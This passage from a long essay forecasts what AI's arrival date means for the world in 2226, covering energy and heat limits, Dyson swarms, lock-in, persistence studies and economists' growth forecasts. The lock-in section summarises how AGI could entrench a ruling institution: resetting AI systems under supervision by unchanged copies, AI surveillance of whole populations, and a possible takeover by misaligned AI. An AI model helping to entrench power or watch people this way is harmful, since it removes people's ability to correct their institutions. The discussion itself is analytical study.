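
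### Growth without more energy

Energy use has risen more slowly than output. Abbot and Malani calculate that from 1965 to 2020 the world's population grew by 1.54% a year and income per head by 1.73%, while energy use rose by 2.07%. Output per unit of energy therefore rose by about 1.2% a year. If that continued and the population stayed constant, income per head could grow by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use.

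Murphy accepts the trend but thinks it has to end. He made a similar argument in 2011 in *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a post on his blog Do the Math. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion, and the best white lights are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once efficiency stops improving and energy use stops growing, all further economic growth has to come from activities that need almost no physical resources, such as counselling or art dealing.

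He then supposes that half the economy depends on physical resources when energy use stops growing, and that the whole economy continues to grow by 2.3% a year. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would be almost free, although their supply was fixed and nobody could live without them. One person could afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that prices would stop falling well before this, and that economic growth would then stop too. If physical goods never fell below a quarter of the economy, output could at most double after energy use levelled off.

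Abbot and Malani reply that people keep finding ways to get more from the same resources, or to use different ones. A film entertains far more people than a play on a single stage, and builders can fit more homes on the same land by adding floors. They estimate that energy accounts for only about 2% of output today, so something essential can be a small part of the economy. This doesn't fully answer Murphy, because energy has been cheap while its supply was growing, and it could become much more expensive if the supply were fixed.

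Abbot and Malani's own model does not give a firm date for the waste-heat limit either, because the date depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They represent this with a parameter, β, and estimates of it range from 0.9 to 7.2 across different parts of the economy. At the median estimate of 2.5, the economy reaches the limit in less than a century. At 1.1 it takes almost two centuries, and at 0.9 it never happens. They present this as a reason to distrust confident dates, including their own.

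The disagreement matters a great deal for 2226 if growth is slow, but very little if it is fast. If output per unit of energy keeps rising by 1.2% a year, it will be about 11 times today's level by 2226. The economy that starts in 2030 and grows by 3% a year would then need only about 33 times today's energy, and its waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.4°C. At 10% growth, the same improvement delays reaching the sunlight ceiling from 2124 to about 2138, and at 30% the delay is only two years.

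AI might raise efficiency much faster than this, especially if most of the economy were computing, which has improved far more quickly than motors or lamps. An economy could then keep growing after its energy use reached the Sun's output, and one that reached that point in 2146 would have had 65 more years to improve than one that reached it in 2211. The "no difference" result at 30% therefore applies to energy, and to wealth only if efficiency has also reached its limits or improves at the same pace regardless of when AI arrives.

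### Whether industry in space could grow at 30%

Industry has to double about 44 times to go from today's energy use to the Sun's output, and the last 31 doublings have to happen mostly in space. At 30% growth a year, each doubling takes about two years and eight months. The usual design for collecting that much energy is a Dyson swarm, proposed by the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1960, in which a huge number of separate solar collectors orbit the Sun.

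Some living things copy themselves much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and moving parts, can double their mass in less than a week. At the other extreme, a detailed 1980 engineering design for a self-copying space probe would have taken 500 years to make one copy, mostly because the probe collected fuel so slowly. The part that did the copying would have weighed 500 tons alone. The rate needed for the calculation is somewhere between these extremes.

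*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the most ambitious plan. Machines on Mercury mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and launch them into orbit, where the collectors supply energy for more mining. With a construction cycle of about five years, the machines would take the planet apart in roughly three decades. At 30% a year, industry would grow only about 2,600-fold in that time, so the plan assumes far faster growth than the arrival cases do.

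They aimed to show what the laws of physics allow. They assume that people can eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task, and they expect self-copying machines and AI to become available over the next few millennia. The plan is therefore good evidence that physics allows a Dyson swarm, but much weaker evidence that one could exist by 2146.

Heat is one of the more serious difficulties with the plan, which The Quantum Milkman critiques in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, or an average of about 2 × 10^21 watts over thirty years. If the machines released even a tenth of that as heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 2,300°C to radiate it away, hot enough to melt rock and iron. Builders could avoid this by working more slowly or using only part of the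 planet, since thin collectors would need much less material.

Later proposals are more modest. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates that a swarm could power Earth about fifty years after the first launch to Mars, perhaps by 2090. A related abstract, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, describes more than 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched by electromagnetic accelerators. The timetable assumed that a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, which did not happen. If a swarm supplied only as much energy as people use today, nearly all of the 44 doublings would still remain.

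*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) considers a fully robotic factory of this kind beyond present technology. It proposes one that astronauts would guide on site, or that people on Earth would control remotely if it were on the Moon. This is a fair description of robotics in 2021, but a weaker objection to the arrival cases, which assume AI and robots that can do nearly all human work.

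Materials could slow growth well before industry left Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that supplying 100 times today's energy with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits. Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that at low concentrations, and engineers might find substitutes. But if AI arrived in 2030 and growth was 30% a year, the world would need this much energy by about 2047, which would leave little time to develop new ways of mining.

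A completed swarm might also be hard to maintain. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes an analysis by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who notes that collectors need orbits at many angles to catch the Sun's light in every direction. Those orbits cross, so the collectors can collide unless something keeps steering them. Collisions are a greater danger to an abandoned swarm than to one that AI maintains, and no swarm in the arrival cases would be more than about eighty years old when complete.

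If industry grows more slowly in space than on Earth, the arrival date matters again. Suppose growth is 30% a year until energy use equals the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 10% afterwards. An economy that starts growing this way in 2030 and one that starts in 2100 both use less energy than the Sun's total output in 2226, but the earlier one is nearly 500 times larger. A 70-year delay at 30% growth therefore makes no difference only if industry expands very fast in space or stays on Earth.

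### The speed of light

An economy that used all the Sun's output could grow further only by using other stars. At 30% a year, it would need a second Sun's worth of energy within two years and eight months, but light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Growth at that rate would have to stop, whatever the technology. Slower growth would reach the same limit later. By Nachtrieb and Smith's method, an economy growing by 10% a year by adding stars would have to expand faster than light once its frontier was about 31 light years away.

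Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes that travel at 50 to 99% of the speed of light and copy themselves on arrival. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within reach, so distance would limit expansion much more than energy would. If each economy launched probes at 80% of the speed of light when it reached the Sun's output, those launched in 2146 would be up to 64 light years away by 2226, close enough to have reached any of several thousand stars. Those launched in 2211 would have travelled up to 12 light years and could have reached about thirty. The arrival date would still affect how far people or their machines had spread, even if the two economies used the same amount of energy at home.

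### How much of the uncertainty comes from the date

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from about 2029 to about 2126, with a 10% chance of a later arrival or none. The next table compares the two ends of that interval at each growth rate.

| Growth after arrival | How much larger output is in 2226 if AI arrives in 2029 instead of 2126 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.6 times |
| 10%, with industry in space | About 1,500 times |
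| 10%, with industry only on Earth | No difference |
| 30%, with industry in space | About 11 times |
| 30%, with industry only on Earth | No difference |

At 30% growth a year, AI has to arrive by about 2116 for the economy's energy use to reach the Sun's output by 2226. Under Ord's distribution, the chance of that is nearly nine in ten, and any arrival date before the cutoff leads to the same energy use in 2226. If industry stays on Earth and grows by 10% a year, AI has to arrive by about 2158 for energy use to match what the planet receives by 2226, and the chance of that is above nine in ten.

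The growth rate matters much more than the arrival date. If AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median date, output in 2226 is about 330 times today's if it grows 3% a year after that, and about 77 million times today's if it grows 10%. That difference is more than 200,000-fold, far larger than anything in the table. Knowing how fast the economy will grow after AI arrives, and whether industry will leave Earth, would help more in forecasting its physical size in 2226 than knowing the exact year AI arrives.

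The date matters again in the last tenth of Ord's distribution. An economy that starts growing at 30% a year in 2150 is about 3,600 times smaller in 2226 than one that has reached the Sun's output. If AI has not arrived by 2226, economic output is only 52 times today's, even with growth of 2% a year for the full two centuries.

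## Whether conditions at the time of arrival leave a lasting mark

If growth reaches 30% a year, an economy that gets advanced AI in 2030 and one that gets it in 2100 can both reach the same physical limit on output before 2226. But they would have gone through the transition under different governments, with different leading companies and different public attitudes to AI. If differences like these last, the arrival date still matters in 2226, even if it no longer affects output.

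### Arrival in 2028 or 2035

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares advanced AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president as now, and the main companies and technologies would be familiar. If advanced AI came that soon, Ord would bet on something like the story in *AI 2027*.

By 2035 Americans would have voted in two more presidential elections, and a burst bubble might have put today's leading AI companies out of business. AI techniques could also be new, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. American limits on chip sales to China might have backfired by giving Chinese firms 13 years to build their own industry, and an invasion of Taiwan could have cut the West off from its biggest chip supplier. AI might have pushed unemployment above 10%, which would make voters and politicians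 consider laws that seem extreme today. People who had warned of an imminent transformation might have lost influence because it had not come.

Ord offers these as possibilities, and some depend on little more than chance, such as who is president when advanced AI arrives. In March, Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival at 28% during the current presidential term and 35% during the next.

How much of this would still be visible in 2226 depends on how easily each feature ends. The table shows the chance that a feature present at the time of arrival, such as a ruling coalition, still exists in 2226, assuming it has the same chance of ending each year.

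| Yearly chance of ending | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2050 | Arrival in 2100 | Arrival in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 1% | 14% | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 84% | 88% | 93% |

An empire that lasts about a century, as the Aztec empire did, has roughly a 1% chance of ending each year. At that rate, most of what surrounded an arrival in 2030 would be gone by 2226, and a late arrival would leave more visible traces only because less time had passed. At 0.1%, the starting conditions probably survive whenever AI arrives, so the date matters because it determines what those conditions are. The case for lock-in is essentially that AI could reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% or much less.

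### How AGI could make an institution last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes that case in three steps. The argument assumes AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it does not require superintelligence. The paper defines a feature as locked in when its long-run fate is uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards, which would include human extinction.

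The first step is to preserve information about goals. A written constitution or scripture contains too little to settle questions its writers never thought of. A group could instead store an AGI that had learned the group's goals in detail, including how they apply to awkward cases, and consult it whenever a new case arose. Digital storage can make copying errors extremely rare. If a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places protects the data from local disasters.

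A dominant institution must then have its goals carried out faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AGIs might not if developers learn to align them. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is probably achievable, because the institution could settle for human-level systems and check them with slow, expensive methods. A harder problem is that AIs have to keep learning to be useful, and learning might change their goals. The institution could reset its working systems often and have unchanged copies supervise them. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers. An institution that feared change enough could even halt philosophy or technological progress.

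The last step is to prevent anyone from disrupting the institution, which Finnveden and his co-authors assume already has uncontested military and economic power. AGIs would run its army, factories and administration, so it could not fall to a strike or a mutiny. It could also watch potential rebels. Hardware that roughly matches a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, using an AI to watch one person day and night would cost almost $90,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times world output. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade. At that rate, the cost per person would be about $2,400 a year by 2042 and $400 by 2052, so total surveillance would be easier to afford if AGI arrived later. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that an institution could get by with much less.

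They limit these claims to what is feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could not later change, and perhaps most people would end up with similar values after enough thought. They also do not claim that lasting institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth if it accepted complete stagnation, and less confident that AI systems would never drift.

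Lasting two centuries is far easier than lasting millions of years, so small flaws in storage or supervision matter little for a forecast of 2226. The assumption that an institution already controls the world matters much more, because gaining that control is the hardest part and the argument doesn't establish how likely it is. The alignment assumption is less of a weakness here, because if it fails, they think the most likely alternative is a takeover by misaligned AI, which would also leave a lasting mark.

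### From ten years in power to two hundred

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers how likely such outcomes are. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. He accepts that almost everything in history has kept changing, but compares the future to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

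Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over what comes after them. Rulers could stay alive indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. Parents and companies could choose the values of the people and AIs they create, so a dictator could have a population designed to approve of him and would not need to spy on it. People could also edit their own minds, and a religious zealot might choose to make his faith immune to evidence. Other mechanisms would remove the usual sources of upheaval. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, no new technology can upset the order. A single world power would have no rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had.

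These mechanisms don't all have to exist when the process begins. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. If it started in 2030, its fifth period would run from 2180 to 2340. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 60% chance of still being in power in 2226. People may therefore need only one decade of secure power at first to shape the world of 2226.

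MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he also puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. These are one philosopher's judgements, and the figure of a third does not come from a model.

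He has better evidence that people would try, since rulers have often used force to entrench their beliefs. In the 13th century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The example also suggests that destroying something is easier than preserving it, because the Cathars did not return even after the papacy lost much of its power.

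### Reasons to expect early differences to fade

The simplest argument that the effects of initial conditions fade is that past attempts at permanence have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology has also changed people's values. Farming brought larger settlements and more acceptance of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread.

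Finnveden and his co-authors, who give these examples, reply that each failure had a cause that AGI or a world government might remove, such as foreign enemies, disloyal soldiers or the death of a leader. This reply weakens the historical argument but does not refute it. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age. If that is right, immortality alone would do little to prolong a regime, which would also have to solve several of the other problems to last.

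Competition is a more serious obstacle because it does not depend on human weakness. If several AI-run institutions with conflicting goals survived, each would have to adopt whatever worked best against the others, regardless of what its founders had wanted. A reader replying to Forethought's summary asks whether natural selection among these institutions would decide the outcome. MacAskill answers that defence might become permanently easier than attack, especially between star systems. But he notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, and by 2226 nearly all of any AI civilisation would still be close to the Sun. Over this period, competition between major powers seems the most likely way for founding differences to disappear.

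Early differences would also fade if societies converged on similar institutions. This could happen because only some institutions work well in a world with AI, or because people who reflect for long enough reach the same moral conclusions. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so most people would probably have ended up farming no matter who farmed first. Similarly, if any company that builds advanced AI has to solve the same problems and accept the same rules, it may not matter much by 2226 which company built it first.

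If AGIs thought as fast as Hanson's ems, and wars and changes of power sped up in proportion, two calendar centuries might contain thousands of years' worth of politics. The effects of early conditions would then have far more chances to fade than the table above assumes. Finnveden and his co-authors think the speed-up would have the opposite effect, because people would find such turmoil so dangerous that they would build unusually stable institutions just to survive their own lifetimes. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one happens probably depends on whether anyone has enough power to impose stability during the change.

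### Events that may have left marks for centuries

Economists have looked for lasting effects in what they call persistence studies, which compare places today with the same places centuries ago. Nathan Nunn found that African countries from which traders shipped more slaves between 1400 and 1900 are poorer now. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that had attacked their Jews in the Middle Ages were more violently anti-Semitic under the Nazis. Melissa Dell found more poverty today in the parts of Peru where the Spanish had forced people to work in mines.

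*Persistence a critical review* (2023) examines seven papers of this kind, including Nunn's, and asks whether a difference lasted, whether the past event caused it, and whether culture carried it from one generation to the next. A town might be poor in both 1600 and 2000 because of its soil rather than anything people did in 1600.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts the statistics behind many of these findings. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied three simple checks to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

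*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) explains why unrelated variables can appear related when researchers compare towns. Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so 250 towns provide much less independent evidence than 250 unrelated cases. Variables also tend to change steadily across a map, as many do from northern to southern Italy, and any two that do so will appear related. Economists usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, is above about 2, which should happen by chance around 5% of the time. In simulations with 250 towns and two unrelated variables that had realistic similarities between neighbours, the t-statistic was above 2 in 38% of cases and above 4 in 8%.

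They then retested 30 published studies with a method that allows for both problems. Only two still had a significant effect at the usual 5% level, and two more at the looser 10% level. When they split the data into a few large regions, the effect was reversed in at least one region in two-thirds of the studies.

Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not prove that the past had no effect. The data may be too weak to detect one. Voth had answered Kelly's earlier criticism in *Persistence* (2020). He accepts that selective reporting and mistaken attribution are common in the field, but questions some of the critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He has a stake in the dispute as a co-author of the German study, and he wrote before the larger retest appeared. Some events probably do leave marks for centuries, but economists can't yet say how often or how strongly.

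Lasting effects can also change direction. *Time-varying persistence*, a post on the political history blog Broadstreet, describes how European colonisers exploited places rich in natural resources and more often built institutions that protected property in poorer ones. By 1995 the poorer places had become the richer ones, because those institutions became valuable only once industrial technology existed. A comparison of the colonies in 1500 and 1650 might have suggested instead that rich places stay rich. Something that seems minor when AI arrives could likewise become important because of a later invention, so it is hard to choose which conditions to preserve, even if some of them last.

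### Shifting the curve and raising it

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord separates changes in timing from permanent improvements. He represents the future as a curve, v(t), which gives the value of humanity's situation at each time t. This works for any definition of value that can be added up over time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future.

Ord describes four ways to change the curve of humanity's value over time. An advancement shifts the whole curve to the left, so everything happens a little earlier. A speed-up compresses the curve, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every time, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage. If humanity's end date is fixed, an advancement of δt years adds about (v_end − v_now) × δt to the area under the curve, where v_end and v_now are the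 curve's heights at the end date and now. An enhancement of 1% adds 1% of the whole area.

Suppose a year at today's quality of life and population has a value of 1, and that this yearly value rises steadily to 5 over the next hundred years and then stays there.

| Change | Value of the year 2226 | Total from 2026 to 2226 | Total over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 800 | About 5 million |
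| Everything happens a year earlier | 5 | 804 | 4 more |
| Everything is 1% better, permanently | 5.05 | 808 | About 50,000 more |

The advancement replaces one year at 1 with one year at 5, so it adds 4 in total. People living in 2226 could not tell that it had happened. The 1% improvement is worth only twice as much by 2226, but it keeps adding value for as long as humanity lasts.

The result changes if faster progress also brings humanity's end forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, gives the example of an invention that causes extinction soon after it is discovered. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then bring extinction forward by a year too. People would lose a year at today's quality of life, which lowers the total by 1, and gain nothing at the end. For each year of uniform delay, which shifts the curve to the right, the total falls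 by 4 if the end date is fixed and rises by 1 if the end date moves.

Ord warns that permanent improvements are rarer than they seem. A scientist who makes even an important discovery ten years before anyone else would have has only made progress happen sooner. A permanent improvement requires changing something that would otherwise never have changed, for example by preventing an extinction or improving a society's values just before they lock in. The lock-in argument therefore matters for more than rulers, because without some form of lock-in, many attempts to improve the future would only make the same improvements arrive earlier.

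### What a delay of a year or two could change

In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their delays have been short so far. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring new safeguards at each threshold.

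Amodei also wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent inspectors inside AI companies. Measures like these could add up to a much longer delay if they applied to the whole industry. If they postponed transformative AI by two years and changed nothing else, output in 2226 would, on the earlier growth assumptions, be about 2% smaller with 3% growth after arrival, 14% smaller with 10% growth, and no smaller with 30% growth.

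In the curve example, a two-year delay to everything reduces total value through the year 2226 by 1%, from 800 to 792. This percentage hardly depends on how good life eventually becomes. If value rose to 50 instead of 5, the delay would reduce the total by 1.3%. Either way, value in the year 2226 would be the same as without the delay.

One permanent loss is not visible in the curve. About 60 million people die every year. If earlier AI would have saved most of them, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 100 million deaths that later progress could not undo. This is the strongest objection to a delay for anyone who cares most about people alive today, though it depends on AI producing cures almost as soon as it arrives.

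A fairly small improvement in safety could outweigh the 1% loss from a two-year delay. Ord uses an illustrative 20% risk that humanity does not survive the near future. At that level of risk, the delay would make up for that loss by 2226 if it raised the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%, and the benefit would keep growing after that. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the calculation can't show that a delay would work. But because so little is lost by waiting, the long-run case for or against a delay depends almost entirely on safety and who ends up in control.

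A delay could improve safety only if safety work continued while AI development slowed. Ord calls this differential progress, since it changes the order of events. Anthropic has described its pause in these terms. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. But its smaller research experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time.

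Two years might also give governments time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving, and writes that within four years AI went from barely producing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In half that time, governments could pass a law, but they probably couldn't learn whether it works.

A two-year delay could easily change who is in office when advanced AI arrives. If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the delay would move it to 2029, after the next American president takes office. That could still matter a great deal in 2226 if whoever holds power during the transition can keep it. But nobody knows whether the next president would handle AI better than the present one. Replacing one unpredictable set of leaders with another can change the future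 without improving it on average, so the expected benefit of a delay has to come from better preparation.

If only the most cautious companies slowed down, they might change who builds advanced AI first but barely affect when it arrives. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. A rival that kept going could take the lead during the two years. If the first developer's values or power then lasted, a delay meant to make AI safer would have given a less cautious company the most influence over the world in 2226.

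## Why near-term and long-term projections disagree

Many economists expect AI to become very capable within a few years and the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate for decades afterwards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

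Economists estimated how likely AI was to reach each of three levels by 2030. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant that can review research papers as well as a good PhD student. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, which makes a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%.

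| Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2045 to 2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | 80% interval if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The rapid scenario is close to the 2030 arrival case. Growth models in which machines replace nearly all labour imply economic growth of 30% a year or more in that scenario, and the economists' median forecast is less than an eighth of that.

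The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or driving many people out of work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, several doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

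Karger and colleagues also measured where the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2050 came from. About 80% came from each person's own uncertainty, 19% from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that such disputes are mainly about the AI and hardly at all about the economics.

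The result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If growth barely differs between scenarios, the likelihood of each one hardly affects the overall growth forecast. Karger and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two people expect rapid progress to raise growth to 6% or 8%, and disagreement about AI matters more than disagreement about its effects. They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the wider dispute, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

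### How long technologies take to spread

The economists' favourite comparison was electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David, which found that electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after it was introduced. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, as owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

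Productivity can even appear to fall during this period, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units with the same number of workers. The new methods are valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output. After the redesign, the 100 workers might produce 115 units.

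*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) suggests that investors may be paying for the later gains before the economy has been through the earlier dip. It cites a 2026 PwC study in which the returns from AI went mostly to firms that already had strong complementary capabilities. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds modest effects across the economy and larger ones in experiments, and attributes the gap partly to the time firms need to reorganise. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites research showing that computers also improved firms' performance through changes in organisation, not through hardware alone.

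Use of AI is spreading faster than electricity did. A Gallup poll cited by Anthropic (2025) found that AI use at work had nearly doubled in two years. Karger and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of American work hours involved generative AI in 2024. If that share also doubled every two years, it would reach 27% in 2030. The economists' median forecast was 10%, or 24% if AI progress is rapid. This comparison is rough, because the number of people who use AI can grow faster than the share of work hours that involve it. Wide use also doesn't guarantee large gains, as the factories with one big electric motor showed.

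Slow diffusion explains the AI experts' forecasts better than the economists'. If slow diffusion were the main obstacle, growth after rapid progress should be much higher in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. The AI experts' median rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, but the economists' only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Most economists evidently expect something more lasting to hold growth down, such as demography or the weak links that still need people.

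### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for slow diffusion. They treat AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the changes people make to use those products. These changes happen only as fast as organisations and laws adapt, however fast the methods improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

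This is a claim about speed, and it leaves room for very large changes by 2226. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the view seems to allow gradual progress to something like AGI within a few decades. It also raises the question of how people would then earn a living. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, but it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced that too.

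*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies. Sarma and colleagues report a more specific version of this objection. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AGI might learn a job as it worked, adapt to the firm that used it, and solve the problems that delayed its own adoption. If so, the history of electricity would be a good guide only until AGI arrived. This is the most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, though it applies better to office software than to hospitals, courts or power stations, where rules that people want to keep often cause the delay.

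Over two centuries, a long delay may matter little. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 but takes 40 years to affect growth. Under the assumptions of the earlier arrival cases, output in 2226 would be about a third smaller with 3% growth after the delay, one-twentieth as large with 10% growth, and no smaller with 30% growth. Someone who expects little change by 2050 but a transformed world by 2226 may therefore just expect AI to spread slowly.

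### One percentage point over two centuries

Forecasts that look almost the same in 2050 can describe very different worlds in 2226. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast, about as much as it has grown since 2016. If growth then stayed at 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% in the overall forecast, the economy would be seven times as large in the rapid scenario by 2226.

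The economists' 80% interval for annual growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%. If those rates held from 2026, output in 2050 would be 1.3 times its starting level at the low end and 5 times at the high end. By 2226, it would be 7 times at the low end and 750,000 times at the high end. The economists were forecasting growth for only five years in the late 2040s, and few would expect either rate to last for two centuries.

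Economists and people who expect explosive growth already disagree widely about the near term, so compounding can't explain their disagreement. Twenty years of 3.5% annual growth doubles output, while 20 years at 30% multiplies it by 190.

### Capability, adoption and control

Some disagreements disappear when forecasters specify which event they are predicting. A person might expect AI to be able to do most work by 2032, to actually do most of it by 2065, and to control most important decisions by 2200. She could then predict a fairly ordinary economy in 2040 and a world run by AI in 2226 without contradicting herself.

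The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave similar dates. They thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100 but didn't expect AI to be in charge until 2450. It is harder to explain why the AI researchers gave dates decades apart for automating every task and automating every occupation, since both questions were about capability.

To prevent this confusion, Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that laws, customs or technical difficulties might delay its use. They also counted an ability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Confusion over definitions therefore probably explains little of the gap between the economists' forecasts of AI and their forecasts of growth. A few respondents said, however, that American output may be a poor measure of a radically changed world, or that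 the United States may no longer exist in it.

### Why 2226 can be easier to forecast than 2053

Forecasting errors usually build up over time. For example, an error in the growth rate compounds. Random good and bad years matter much less, because they partly cancel out.

A limit can reverse this, just as Bostrom's traveller is easier to place at the end of her journey than an hour into it.

The table applies this to two forecasters who agree that AI arrives in 2030, but one expects growth of 10% afterwards and the other expects 30%. In both cases, industry stays on Earth, energy use rises in line with output, and growth stops at about 500 times today's output, when waste heat has warmed the planet by about 6°C.

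| Year | Output with 10% growth, compared with 2026 | Output with 30% growth, compared with 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.8 times | 15 times | 5 |
| 2053 | 10 times | 450 times | 47 |
| 2075 | 79 times | 500 times | 6 |
| 2226 | 500 times | 500 times | 1 |

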